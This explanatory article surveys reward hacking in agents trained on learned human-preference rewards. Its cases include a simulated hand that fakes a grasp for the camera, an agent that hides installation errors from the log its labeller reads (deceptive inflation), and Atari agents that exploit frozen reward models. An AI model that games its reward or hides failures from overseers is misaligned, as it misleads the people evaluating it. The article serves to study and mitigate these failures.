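# Unintended behaviour in agents trained on rewards learned from human preferences

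## How an agent is trained on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a machine on tasks that people can recognise when they see them done but cannot easily put into a formula. People watch pairs of short clips of the machine's behaviour and pick the better one in each pair. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and the machine then trains to earn a high score from the reward model. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. It became famous much later as one of the steps in making ChatGPT. A characteristic fault of the method is that the machine sometimes finds behaviour that the reward model scores highly but nobody wanted. In one case, a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

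The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. In Hopper, a standard test task with a simulated one-legged robot, the *agent* is the program that controls the leg. At every time step it receives an observation, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, and sends back an action, a set of torques for the motors. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action from what it observes. The sequence of observations and actions in one run is a *trajectory*, and a second or two cut out of that run is a *segment*. In the ordinary set-up, the environment also returns a number after each action, called the reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted. If the discount multiplies a reward by 0.995 for each step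 of delay, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.61 of its original value. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to increase the average return.

A programmer can easily reward an agent for hopping forward by measuring the distance it covers, but a reward for doing a backflip is much harder to write down. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

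### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the training loop that later work still follows. It begins with a policy whose weights are random, so Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, flops about. The software cuts 1.5-second segments from the recorded trajectories and shows a labeller two of them side by side. The labeller can choose the left or right one, call a tie, or click "can't tell". Paid contractors did most of the labelling, taking three to five seconds per answer. Their instructions for plain hopping were to favour movement to the right, use height as a tiebreaker, and judge only what they saw in the clip. The software stores a choice in the database as full weight on the chosen segment, stores a tie as half the weight on each, and discards "can't tell" answers.

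The reward model then trains on the database. For the robot tasks, it is a small network with two layers of 64 units that takes an observation and an action and outputs one number, the learned reward for that step. The policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the learned reward in place of the environment's. As the policy changes, it produces behaviour that no labeller has seen, so labellers compare new pairs, the reward model trains again, and the cycle repeats. In practice, all these processes run at the same time. A quarter of the robot comparisons come from the random policy at the start. The rate of new comparisons then declines, reaching half its initial value after two million time steps.

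To choose which pairs a person should compare, Christiano and colleagues train three reward models on different resamplings of the data, draw ten times as many candidate pairs as they need, and keep the pairs for which the three models' predictions differ most. They call this method crude, and it made the results worse on some tasks.

The researchers mostly tested the method on tasks whose reward they already knew. They hid this *true reward* from the agent and used it only to measure the agent's performance. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robot tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained directly on the true reward, although each human-labelled result comes from a single run. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. Agents trained on human labels beat the ordinary method at the driving game Enduro but never got past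 the first level of Qbert.

### From choices to scores

The reward model gives a number for every step, but the labeller only gives a choice between two clips. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the learned rewards summed over the first and the second segment. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first is

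$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

If the sums are 3 and 1, this gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings determines the predicted chance that one beats the other.

Training then adjusts the network so that its predictions fit the recorded answers. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

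$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\big],$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the weights from the database: 1 and 0 for a clear choice of the first segment, one half each for a tie. In the example, a labeller who picks the first segment adds only 0.13 to the loss. One who picks the second adds 2.13, and the network's weights shift to narrow or reverse the gap. A tie pulls the two sums together.

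People also click the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random, which lowers a predicted probability of 0.88 to 0.84 and caps all predictions at 0.95. Without this allowance, one mistake on an easy pair could badly distort the scores.

The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. Sums of 103 and 101 give the same prediction as sums of 3 and 1, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, and the experimenters rescale the scores before using them to train the policy. The sum also doesn't show which moment in a clip earned the reward. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons determine the relative order of clips but not a unique reward for each step. This matters most when people judge a clip by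 something other than the sum of its rewards.

### Why the learned reward is only a stand-in

Labellers in the 2017 experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model had to extrapolate to the rest. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, but the experimenters dropped that penalty because labellers could not see torque in a video. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the learned function as a surrogate for the true reward, and point out that the approach tacitly assumes that the best policy for the surrogate is also the best policy for the true reward.

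That assumption is weak because training a policy is a search for high scores, and a high score can come from good behaviour or from a mistake in the reward model. Suppose a thousand behaviours are equally good and the model's errors on them follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors cancel on average, but the search selects the behaviour with the top score, which will be overrated by about 3.2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, argues more generally that a model can be accurate on average over the comparisons it has seen while optimisation concentrates on the places where it is most wrong.

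The search also changes what the reward model has to score. The model was trained on clips of earlier policies, and the newer policy may spend its time in situations that were rare or absent in those clips. This difference between the behaviour in the training data and the behaviour the model later scores is called *distribution shift*. Good *held-out accuracy*, the share of comparisons kept out of training that the model predicts correctly, is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the model will score new behaviour well, because the held-out clips also come from earlier policies. The 2017 loop addresses this by continuing to collect human comparisons as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their comparisons at the beginning and froze the reward model, the agents sometimes learned behaviour that the researchers call bizarre.

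In everyday use, *reward hacking* means behaviour that earns a high learned or specified reward while failing at what people wanted. This definition leaves some cases unclear. For example, an agent trained on the exact opposite of the true reward will behave terribly, but it seems odd to call that hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines the term relative to a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving that the designers had in mind. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic simulator, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true goal is to reduce total commuting time. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes under normal driving, but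 this correlation breaks down when an agent optimises hard for speed.

*Overoptimisation* describes the course of training rather than a kind of behaviour. It means maximising the learned reward past the point where the true reward begins to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes it as a regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. An agent can be well past its peak true reward and still do better than the base policy. Such an agent is overoptimised but has not hacked its reward in Laidlaw's sense.

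### Staying near a reference policy

If the reward model is reliable only near the behaviour it trained on, one can make the policy pay for moving away. This needs a measure of distance, and the usual one is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that choose among outcomes $y$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

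The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is zero when the two agree. If the reference splits evenly between two outcomes and the policy splits 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37. It is infinite if the policy can produce an outcome that has zero probability under the reference.

The policy then maximises its expected learned reward $\hat r$ minus the penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

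The number $\tau$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\tau},$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each outcome keeps its old probability, multiplied by the exponential of its scaled reward. To see why, put $\pi^*$ into the objective. It becomes $\tau \log Z - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and since a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

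A small example shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy does something ordinary 999 times in 1,000 and something odd once. The reward model gives the ordinary behaviour a 3 and wrongly gives the odd behaviour, which is worthless, a 10. With $\tau = 1$ the odd behaviour's share rises from 0.1% to 52%. With $\tau = 5$ it rises only to 0.4%. However, the formula treats a mistaken 10 and a deserved 10 the same way, so a rare and excellent behaviour would stay just as rare. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate but also limits how much the policy can learn.

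Christiano and colleagues did not penalise policies for moving away from the starting policy. Their policies started from random weights, so there was little useful behaviour to preserve. The penalty became standard with language models, where the starting policy is already competent. Most measurements of overoptimisation also come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a fixed reward model so that they could measure the "true" reward exactly. The true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declined.

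Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on how far it is safe to go. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Their theory makes the strong simplification that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve, but the formula closely fitted their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments were on text, so the same numbers may not hold for a robot.

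The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but over many steps small changes in action can add up and carry a robot or a car somewhere the reference policy never goes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with a related measure, the chi-squared divergence. In their tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and a language model, penalties based on the situations visited gave a higher true reward than training without them.

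### Robots, planners and language models in 2025 and 2026

Work on physical robots has kept the reward model more often than the other parts of the 2017 method. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a robot arm to fold shorts, move toast to a plate with a spatula and set a table. They found that the standard policy-training algorithm needs too many trial runs to use on real hardware. Their policy instead learns to imitate recorded behaviour together with the scores that the behaviour received, and at run time the operator sets the desired scores high. Labellers name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two runs on each, rather than giving one overall verdict. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this method beat training on success signals or on single verdicts by 38 percentage points.

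The labeller can also be a model. In *SPEAR* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) compares the trajectories, and the loop otherwise looks much like the one from 2017. *VL-DPO* (2026) uses the same kind of labeller for a model that predicts driving trajectories, but leaves out the separate reward model. It can do so because the solution above can be rearranged to calculate, from a policy and its reference, the reward for which that policy would be optimal. This makes it possible to fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

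A planner optimises the learned reward without training a policy on it. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), the robot simulates 256 variations of a 20-step plan at every time step and scores them with the learned reward. It then averages the plans with weights proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$, carries out the first action, and plans again. These weights solve the KL-penalised objective, with $\lambda$ in place of $\tau$. The variations serve as the reference policy, and they come from adding noise to the plan of a policy that imitates earlier behaviour. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the penalty vanishes and the planner takes the plan with the highest score.

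For language models, the prompt takes the place of the observation, and the whole response usually counts as a single action. Developers first train the model on good example answers, then fit a reward model to comparisons of responses. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model with the KL penalty, using the model from the first stage as the reference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026) describes this procedure as one part of a longer process. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, developers now also train on the result of the check. They still use learned preferences for style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

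## A simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the research by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot whose task was to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. Labellers in the experiments judged each robot from video, and in this case the video showed a flat picture from one direction, with few clues to depth. They preferred clips that seemed to show a grasp, the reward model learned to score such clips highly, and the policy learned to produce more of them.

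The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene so that labellers could judge depth more easily. OpenAI reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. The post devotes three sentences and one animation to the case. It doesn't include how many comparisons the labellers made, how often the hand faked a grasp, or whether the robot grasped properly after the lines were added. Later retellings have not supplied these details. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their makers, 16 of them with new first-hand material, but its account of the grasping robot comes from the 2017 post. The case is good evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but gives almost no indication of how common it is.

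### Why the robot did not need to intend anything

Ordinary training is enough to explain the behaviour, but OpenAI's post says such policies "trick the evaluators", which makes it sound as if the robot had a plan.

Suppose an untrained hand drifts in front of the object in one run out of 100, and closes its fingers around it in one run out of 10,000. If labellers can't tell the clips apart, their labels won't train the reward model to score the two behaviours differently, even if it receives the exact positions of the hand and the object. Training the policy on this reward then makes both behaviours more likely. Under the KL-penalised solution in the previous section, two outcomes with the same learned reward keep their relative odds, so the fake grasp remains 100 times as common as the real one however much the policy is optimised. Without the penalty, training will usually find the fake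 first. Once the policy earns a high score that way, further training does little to teach it the finger movements that a real grasp requires.

The fake grasp may earn a higher score than real attempts. Suppose labellers mistake every clip of the fake for a grasp and score it 1, while a hand that really tries to grasp visibly drops the object one time in five and scores 0 when it does. Real attempts then average 0.8, and the fake earns 1 every time. The policy doesn't need any concept of a camera or a labeller for this to happen.

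### A labeller who sees only part of the state

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens in general when labellers have an incomplete view. In their model, the agent sees the full state of the environment, while the labeller sees only an observation of it, such as a camera image or a log file. Let $s$ be everything that happens in a run, $O(s)$ what the labeller sees of it, and $G(s)$ its true return. Different runs can look the same, so the labeller has a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which gives a probability to each run $s'$ that might lie behind the picture. The labeller values the clip at the average

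$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

For example, a labeller might value a real grasp at 1 and a fake one at 0. If they think a clip has an 80% chance of showing a real grasp, they value the clip at 0.8, whether the grasp is real or fake.

The labeller chooses between clips according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using these apparent returns. The training algorithm treats the choices as if the labeller saw everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant, and the policy maximises its average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of its average true return, $J$.

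Lang and colleagues measure the labeller's mistakes with two quantities. The overestimation error of a run is $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and the underestimation error is $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. They define two ways a policy can fail compared with a truly best policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return. They call this deceptive because the policy systematically causes false beliefs, though the definition doesn't require intent. In *overjustification*, the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return, because it gives up something of value to make its good behaviour visible. They give the example of a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A robot hand might do something similar by repeatedly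 turning the object towards the camera and never putting it down.

Their main theorem assumes that observations contain no randomness and that training finds a policy with the highest possible apparent return. If this policy is not truly best, and a truly best policy does not have the highest apparent return, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the truly best one. The proof is short. For each run, $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

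$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

Going from the truly best policy to the trained one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side rises. The right side must rise too, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. A rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation, since $J_{\text{obs}}$ has also risen, and a fall in underestimation is overjustification, since $J$ has also fallen.

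The theorem is therefore nearly true by definition. It classifies the possible failures but doesn't predict how often a given camera will cause them. It also doesn't apply when real and fake grasps tie for the highest apparent return. In that case, the outcome depends on which behaviour is easier to learn.

Several of the assumptions favour the training method. The labeller has fixed goals, correctly averages over everything that might have happened, and never runs out of patience. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't like this and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. I think the fixed belief is the only assumption that could make the model too pessimistic.

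 In the model, the labeller's suspicions stay the same while the policy changes, whereas somebody at OpenAI evidently noticed what the hand was doing.

### A hidden failure that looks better than no failure

An example from the same paper shows how a labeller who sees only part of an agent's behaviour can rank bad behaviour above good. An agent installs software, and the labeller reads only the log. The agent has already installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off error messages during the installation, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. In the version used here, a hidden failure loses 1 point more than an open one, and the installation succeeds one time in five.

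The true average returns are then:

- stopping: 1
- trying openly: 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × (−4) = −1
- trying with errors hidden: 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × (−5) = −1.8

Stopping is best and hiding is worst. But a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, containing only a success message for the driver. Suppose the labeller thinks such a log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure. The labeller would then value it at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. An agent that stops produces this log every time, so its apparent return is −2. An agent that hides errors produces it only when it fails, which is in 80% of runs, and visibly succeeds in the rest. Its apparent return is 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0.6, the highest of the three.

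| Behaviour | True return | Apparent return at 50% suspicion | Apparent return at 90% suspicion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try openly | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Try with errors hidden | −1.8 | 0.6 | −1.32 |

At 50% suspicion, the labeller overrates the agent that hides by 2.4 points on average and never overrates the agent that stops, so this is deceptive inflation. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification because the labeller underrates stopping by 3 points and never underrates hiding.

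More suspicion doesn't make the agent stop, which would be the right behaviour. At 90% suspicion, trying openly looks best, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to avoid producing an ambiguous log. This is overjustification without deceptive inflation. When the chance of success is above zero and below one third, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best. Suspicion makes hiding look worse, but it counts against stopping more, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log.

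The labeller's suspicion works better when the installation is more likely to succeed. If the chance of success is above one third, trying openly is actually best, and the labeller's choices favour it once suspicion exceeds five sixths. Lang and colleagues tested this kind of threshold by training an agent on a simulated labeller's choices, with a 50% chance of success, and the agent's behaviour switched where the theory predicted.

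### More cameras, warier labellers and later checks

The obvious remedy for the robot hand is to give the labeller a better view, and the theory supports this. If runs with different true returns always look different, and the labeller interprets them correctly, the apparent return equals the true return and this source of error disappears. The white lines improved the view modestly by making depth visible without a second camera. A camera at the side would also have shown the gap between the hand and the object. However, extra views help only if they distinguish the behaviours that training might produce. An object wedged against the fingers could look firmly held from both cameras until the hand tried to lift it.

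Telling labellers what they can't see helps much less. The labeller in the theory already knows that the view is incomplete, and the software example still fails. If a real and a fake grasp produce identical clips, a warier labeller rates both lower. In principle, a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the current policy behaves would be an exception, because their feedback would match the true average return. But someone who knew that much could judge the policy without watching any clips.

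The experimenters could instead build the labeller's limited view into the training algorithm. If they know what the labeller believes after seeing each clip, they can look for a reward whose returns, averaged over those beliefs, reproduce the labeller's choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small software settings where the standard method had failed. The new method found the best policy under the true reward in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors.

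The robot hand illustrates why that failure remains. Suppose the labeller believes that a clip has a 50% chance of showing a real grasp, and values it at 0.5. This value fits a reward of 1 for a real grasp and 0 for a fake, but it fits the reverse equally well. More comparisons involving the same clip can't reveal which reward is correct. Other clips sometimes can, if they show one of the behaviours unambiguously or if the same states contribute to several runs. When the labeller's choices do determine the true return, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. Describing those beliefs is the harder problem, since nobody looking at a robot has a probability in mind for every possible state of its surroundings.

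Judging the outcome later works if the outcome reveals the failure. A robot that must put the object in a visible box can't succeed by holding its hand in front of the camera. But a later check can also be incomplete. In the software example, testing whether CUDA runs would not distinguish an agent that hid a failure from one that never tried, because CUDA is missing in both cases. The labeller would have to look for the damage the failure caused. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) address a related problem, that evaluators judge language-model agents mainly on final results. The researchers train a second model to inspect the whole run. When full inspection takes too many resources to do every time, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few full inspections with many partial ones that take fewer resources, but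 they don't test this.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a related problem, in which the learning program itself has to estimate hidden states from noisy observations, using a learned model of the environment. They separate the error that shrinks as people make more comparisons from the error caused by a faulty environment model, which more comparisons don't remove. So if a robot's software misjudges where the object is, collecting more labels won't by itself correct the learned reward. Their guarantees require the influence of past states to fade quickly, and their experiments use synthetic data. They don't test what happens when a person misreads a video of a robot. A direct test of that would give labellers different views of the same grasping task and count how often the trained hand really held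 the object.

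## Atari agents and reward models that stopped learning

The fake grasp worked because the camera hid relevant information. Nearly everything relevant in an Atari game is on the screen, yet agents trained on comparisons of Atari clips have also ended up doing useless things that earned a high learned reward. In the best-documented cases, the reward model had stopped receiving new comparisons while the agent kept changing. Most of the evidence comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), in which researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents to play nine games without showing the agents the score.

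### Nine games without a score

Six of the games, including Pong and the submarine game Seaquest, had already appeared in the 2017 experiments. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player earns nothing until they get past traps in an underground temple and reach a key, which an agent pressing buttons at random almost never does. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine rounds of each game, and each agent began by learning to imitate those recordings.

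The rest of the loop was close to the one from 2017. Labellers compared clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The reward model took in the last four frames, with the score blacked out, and output a reward for that moment. It learned from 500 comparisons before the main training began and from another 6,300 over the next 50 million steps. At the paper's rate of 750 comparisons an hour, labelling all 6,800 takes about nine hours. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many comparisons. The software picked clips at random, because choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed had not helped.

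In most runs, the labeller was a synthetic one, a program that read the hidden game score and chose the clip with more points. It made no mistakes and needed no breaks, so the researchers could run each experiment three times. Contractors with no background in reinforcement learning labelled clips for a smaller set of runs.

Agents that had both recordings and comparisons outscored agents trained purely by imitation in every game except Private Eye, and they played Pong and Enduro better than people. Agents without the recordings made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

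### A finished reward model and a new agent

For each game, Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the first in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its task should have been easier, because it had the finished reward model from the first step, whereas the first agent had spent much of its training with a half-finished one. In the three games where the new agent did much worse, the learned reward rose during training while the game score collapsed. Training a new agent on a frozen reward model can also serve as a general test of that model.

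The researchers published videos of the failures, and *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of AI systems that exploited their objectives, briefly describes them. In Hero, the agent fires shots that narrowly miss a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it moves as if to grab the key but doesn't take it. In Private Eye, it appears to capture a suspect but captures no one. The reward model had learned to give a high score to whatever usually comes just before success.

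Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to timing, since a label for a whole clip doesn't show which of the 25 steps earned the points. A skilled player who reaches for the key grabs it a moment later, so nearly every clip that shows the reach also shows the grab. A model that places the reward one step too early will therefore predict the comparisons almost perfectly. This error does little harm if the agent completes the grab, because the key then disappears and the agent collects the reward only once. But an agent that reaches and steps back every 25 steps collects the reward 40 times in 1,000 steps without scoring a point.

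The usual checks would not reveal this. For reward models trained on synthetic labels, the learned reward generally agreed well with the game score, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. But this comparison used play from the agent trained alongside the reward model, and that agent presumably took the key when it reached for it.

### Endless rallies in Pong

In their 2017 Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues froze a reward model after it had learned from about 5,000 synthetic comparisons, all of clips from the beginning of training. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the agent trained on this reward model sometimes avoided losing points but did not score any. The result could be a rally that repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

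They attribute this to distribution shift, because the reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. A beginner at Pong misses almost every ball, so its clips contain plenty of lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward model can learn from comparing such clips that missing is bad, but it gets little information about the value of getting the ball past the opponent. Once an agent returns every ball, it has no more misses to avoid, and if the learned reward for winning a point is about zero, further training gives it no incentive to play a shot that ends the rally.

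I think the reward models in Pong and Hero made different mistakes, although *Specification Gaming Examples* makes them sound similar by describing the Pong model as being fooled by the ball bouncing back and forth. The Hero model rewarded near misses, which earned no points in the game, whereas the Pong model left out real points. The Pong failure is also less surprising, because that model was trained only on beginners' play. The models in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye had received comparisons throughout a successful run, and a new agent still found loopholes in them.

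### How continued labelling closes a loophole

An agent that has found an exploit uses it often, so the exploit soon appears in the clips that labellers compare. If a fifth of clips show a near miss, 36% of randomly chosen pairs contain at least one. The synthetic labeller ranks a near miss, which scores no points, below any clip that scored points. If the other clip also scored none, the labeller declares a tie, and training on that tie still narrows the gap between the two clips' learned rewards. The learned reward for near misses falls, and the policy has to get reward from other behaviour.

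Correcting exploits with new labels takes time. Labelling falls from roughly 50 new comparisons per 100,000 steps at the start of training to only 5 at the end, so few new labels are available to correct an exploit that appears late. Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily while the learned reward rose, even when labelling continued, and especially when the labels contained mistakes. The 2017 Atari experiments made the reward model respond faster by training it only on the latest 3,000 comparisons.

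Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model, and suggest that continued human feedback is an effective way to prevent it in Atari games. However, the frozen reward models came from runs with the synthetic labeller, which can't mistake a near miss for a hit, as a person watching a 1.7-second clip might. If people keep making the same mistake, as they did with the robot hand, further comparisons will reinforce the behaviour that exploits it.

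The experiment also changed two things at once, stopping the labels and replacing the agent that had trained alongside the reward model with a new one. The new agent may have found the loophole because it learned to play in a different order. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have stopped the labels and continued training the original agent, or restarted the labels after a collapse to see whether the agent recovered. The paper reports neither test. Freezing the reward model alone doesn't guarantee a collapse, since only three of the nine games showed a large one.

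*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which sets out a research programme based on learned rewards, calls these experiments preliminary and notes that feedback on an agent's behaviour arrives only after the agent has acted. A few bad rounds of Hero do no harm, but a physical robot could injure someone before a labeller sees the clip. The paper proposes collecting feedback on situations the agent has not reached yet. Generated videos of these might leave out important details, so it suggests people could instead describe what to avoid in ordinary language.

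Online feedback also didn't fix a serious failure in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that has to surface before its air runs out. The agents never learned to surface in any version of the experiment. The software hid the end of the game from the agent and substituted a small penalty, and staying down to shoot more enemies was worth more than avoiding that penalty. Surfacing with a full load of rescued divers earns far more than shooting an enemy, but a comparison doesn't record how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label against a clip worth 11 as against one worth 100. With the full set of comparisons and demonstrations, the agent averaged about 500 points, while the same algorithm trained on the real score reached 12,400. Ibarz and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, although the agent was collecting reward in a way that nobody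 wanted.

### Reward pits and other effects of human labels

Agents trained on human labels scored about as well as agents trained on synthetic labels in most games, but better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

People can recognise a promising move before it earns any points, which could help in games that need exploration. Judging by the labels, the human annotator did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This was a form of *reward shaping*, which means rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In these experiments, it produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

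*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a 1998 case that suggests how an agent can get stuck in a loop. An agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal. An Atari agent could do something similar if labellers favour clips of it walking towards a door and treat clips of it walking back as neutral. It could then earn more by walking back and forth repeatedly than by going through the door, which earns the reward only once. Subtracting an equal amount for walking away would cancel the gain over a full loop.

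More labelling of the same kind may not stop the agent from repeatedly approaching the door. The labeller sees less than two seconds of play and can't tell whether this is the agent's first approach or its fiftieth. The reward model receives even less, only four frames at a time. Each new clip of the approach still looks promising, so new comparisons can reinforce the reward model's mistake.

Shaping caused other problems. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball sometimes earned more reward because the restart offered an easy hit. These policies did badly by the game's score, but the labeller had preferred clips without deaths and clips with hits, so the failures were partly in communicating what the agent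 should do.

Labelling mistakes explain some of the remaining gap. The contractors gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes at that rate to synthetic labels, scores fell little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare in that game that most pairs of clips should be ties. If only 2 pairs in 100 differ in score, an error rate of 5% creates more false preferences than there are true ones.

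Two features of the experiment make the comparison between people and the synthetic labeller less certain. Each analysis of a reward model trained on human labels uses a single run. People also labelled clips in batches about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, whereas the synthetic labeller answered every 100,000 steps, so some of the difference in results could come from the delay in human labelling.

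Human shaping can also improve an agent. Ibarz and colleagues think it probably explains the better scores in Beamrider. In the 2017 experiments, people labelling Enduro tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, which gave the agent something to learn from before it could overtake. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the experimenters told labellers to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and human labels worked much better than synthetic ones.

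### Frozen and online reward models since 2025

Recent work on control tasks mostly supports collecting comparisons of the agent's current behaviour. Bakshi and Bose tested remedies for their planner, which searched against a frozen reward model, and found that labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a handwritten reward that an agent can exploit. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and collect comparisons between its trajectories and those of a reference policy. They then use the comparisons to learn a correction, which they add to the handwritten reward. On a set of control tasks known for reward hacking, their method outperformed methods that learned the whole reward from comparisons, and it needed substantially fewer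 comparisons. The labels were simulated, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when a labeller misreads a clip.

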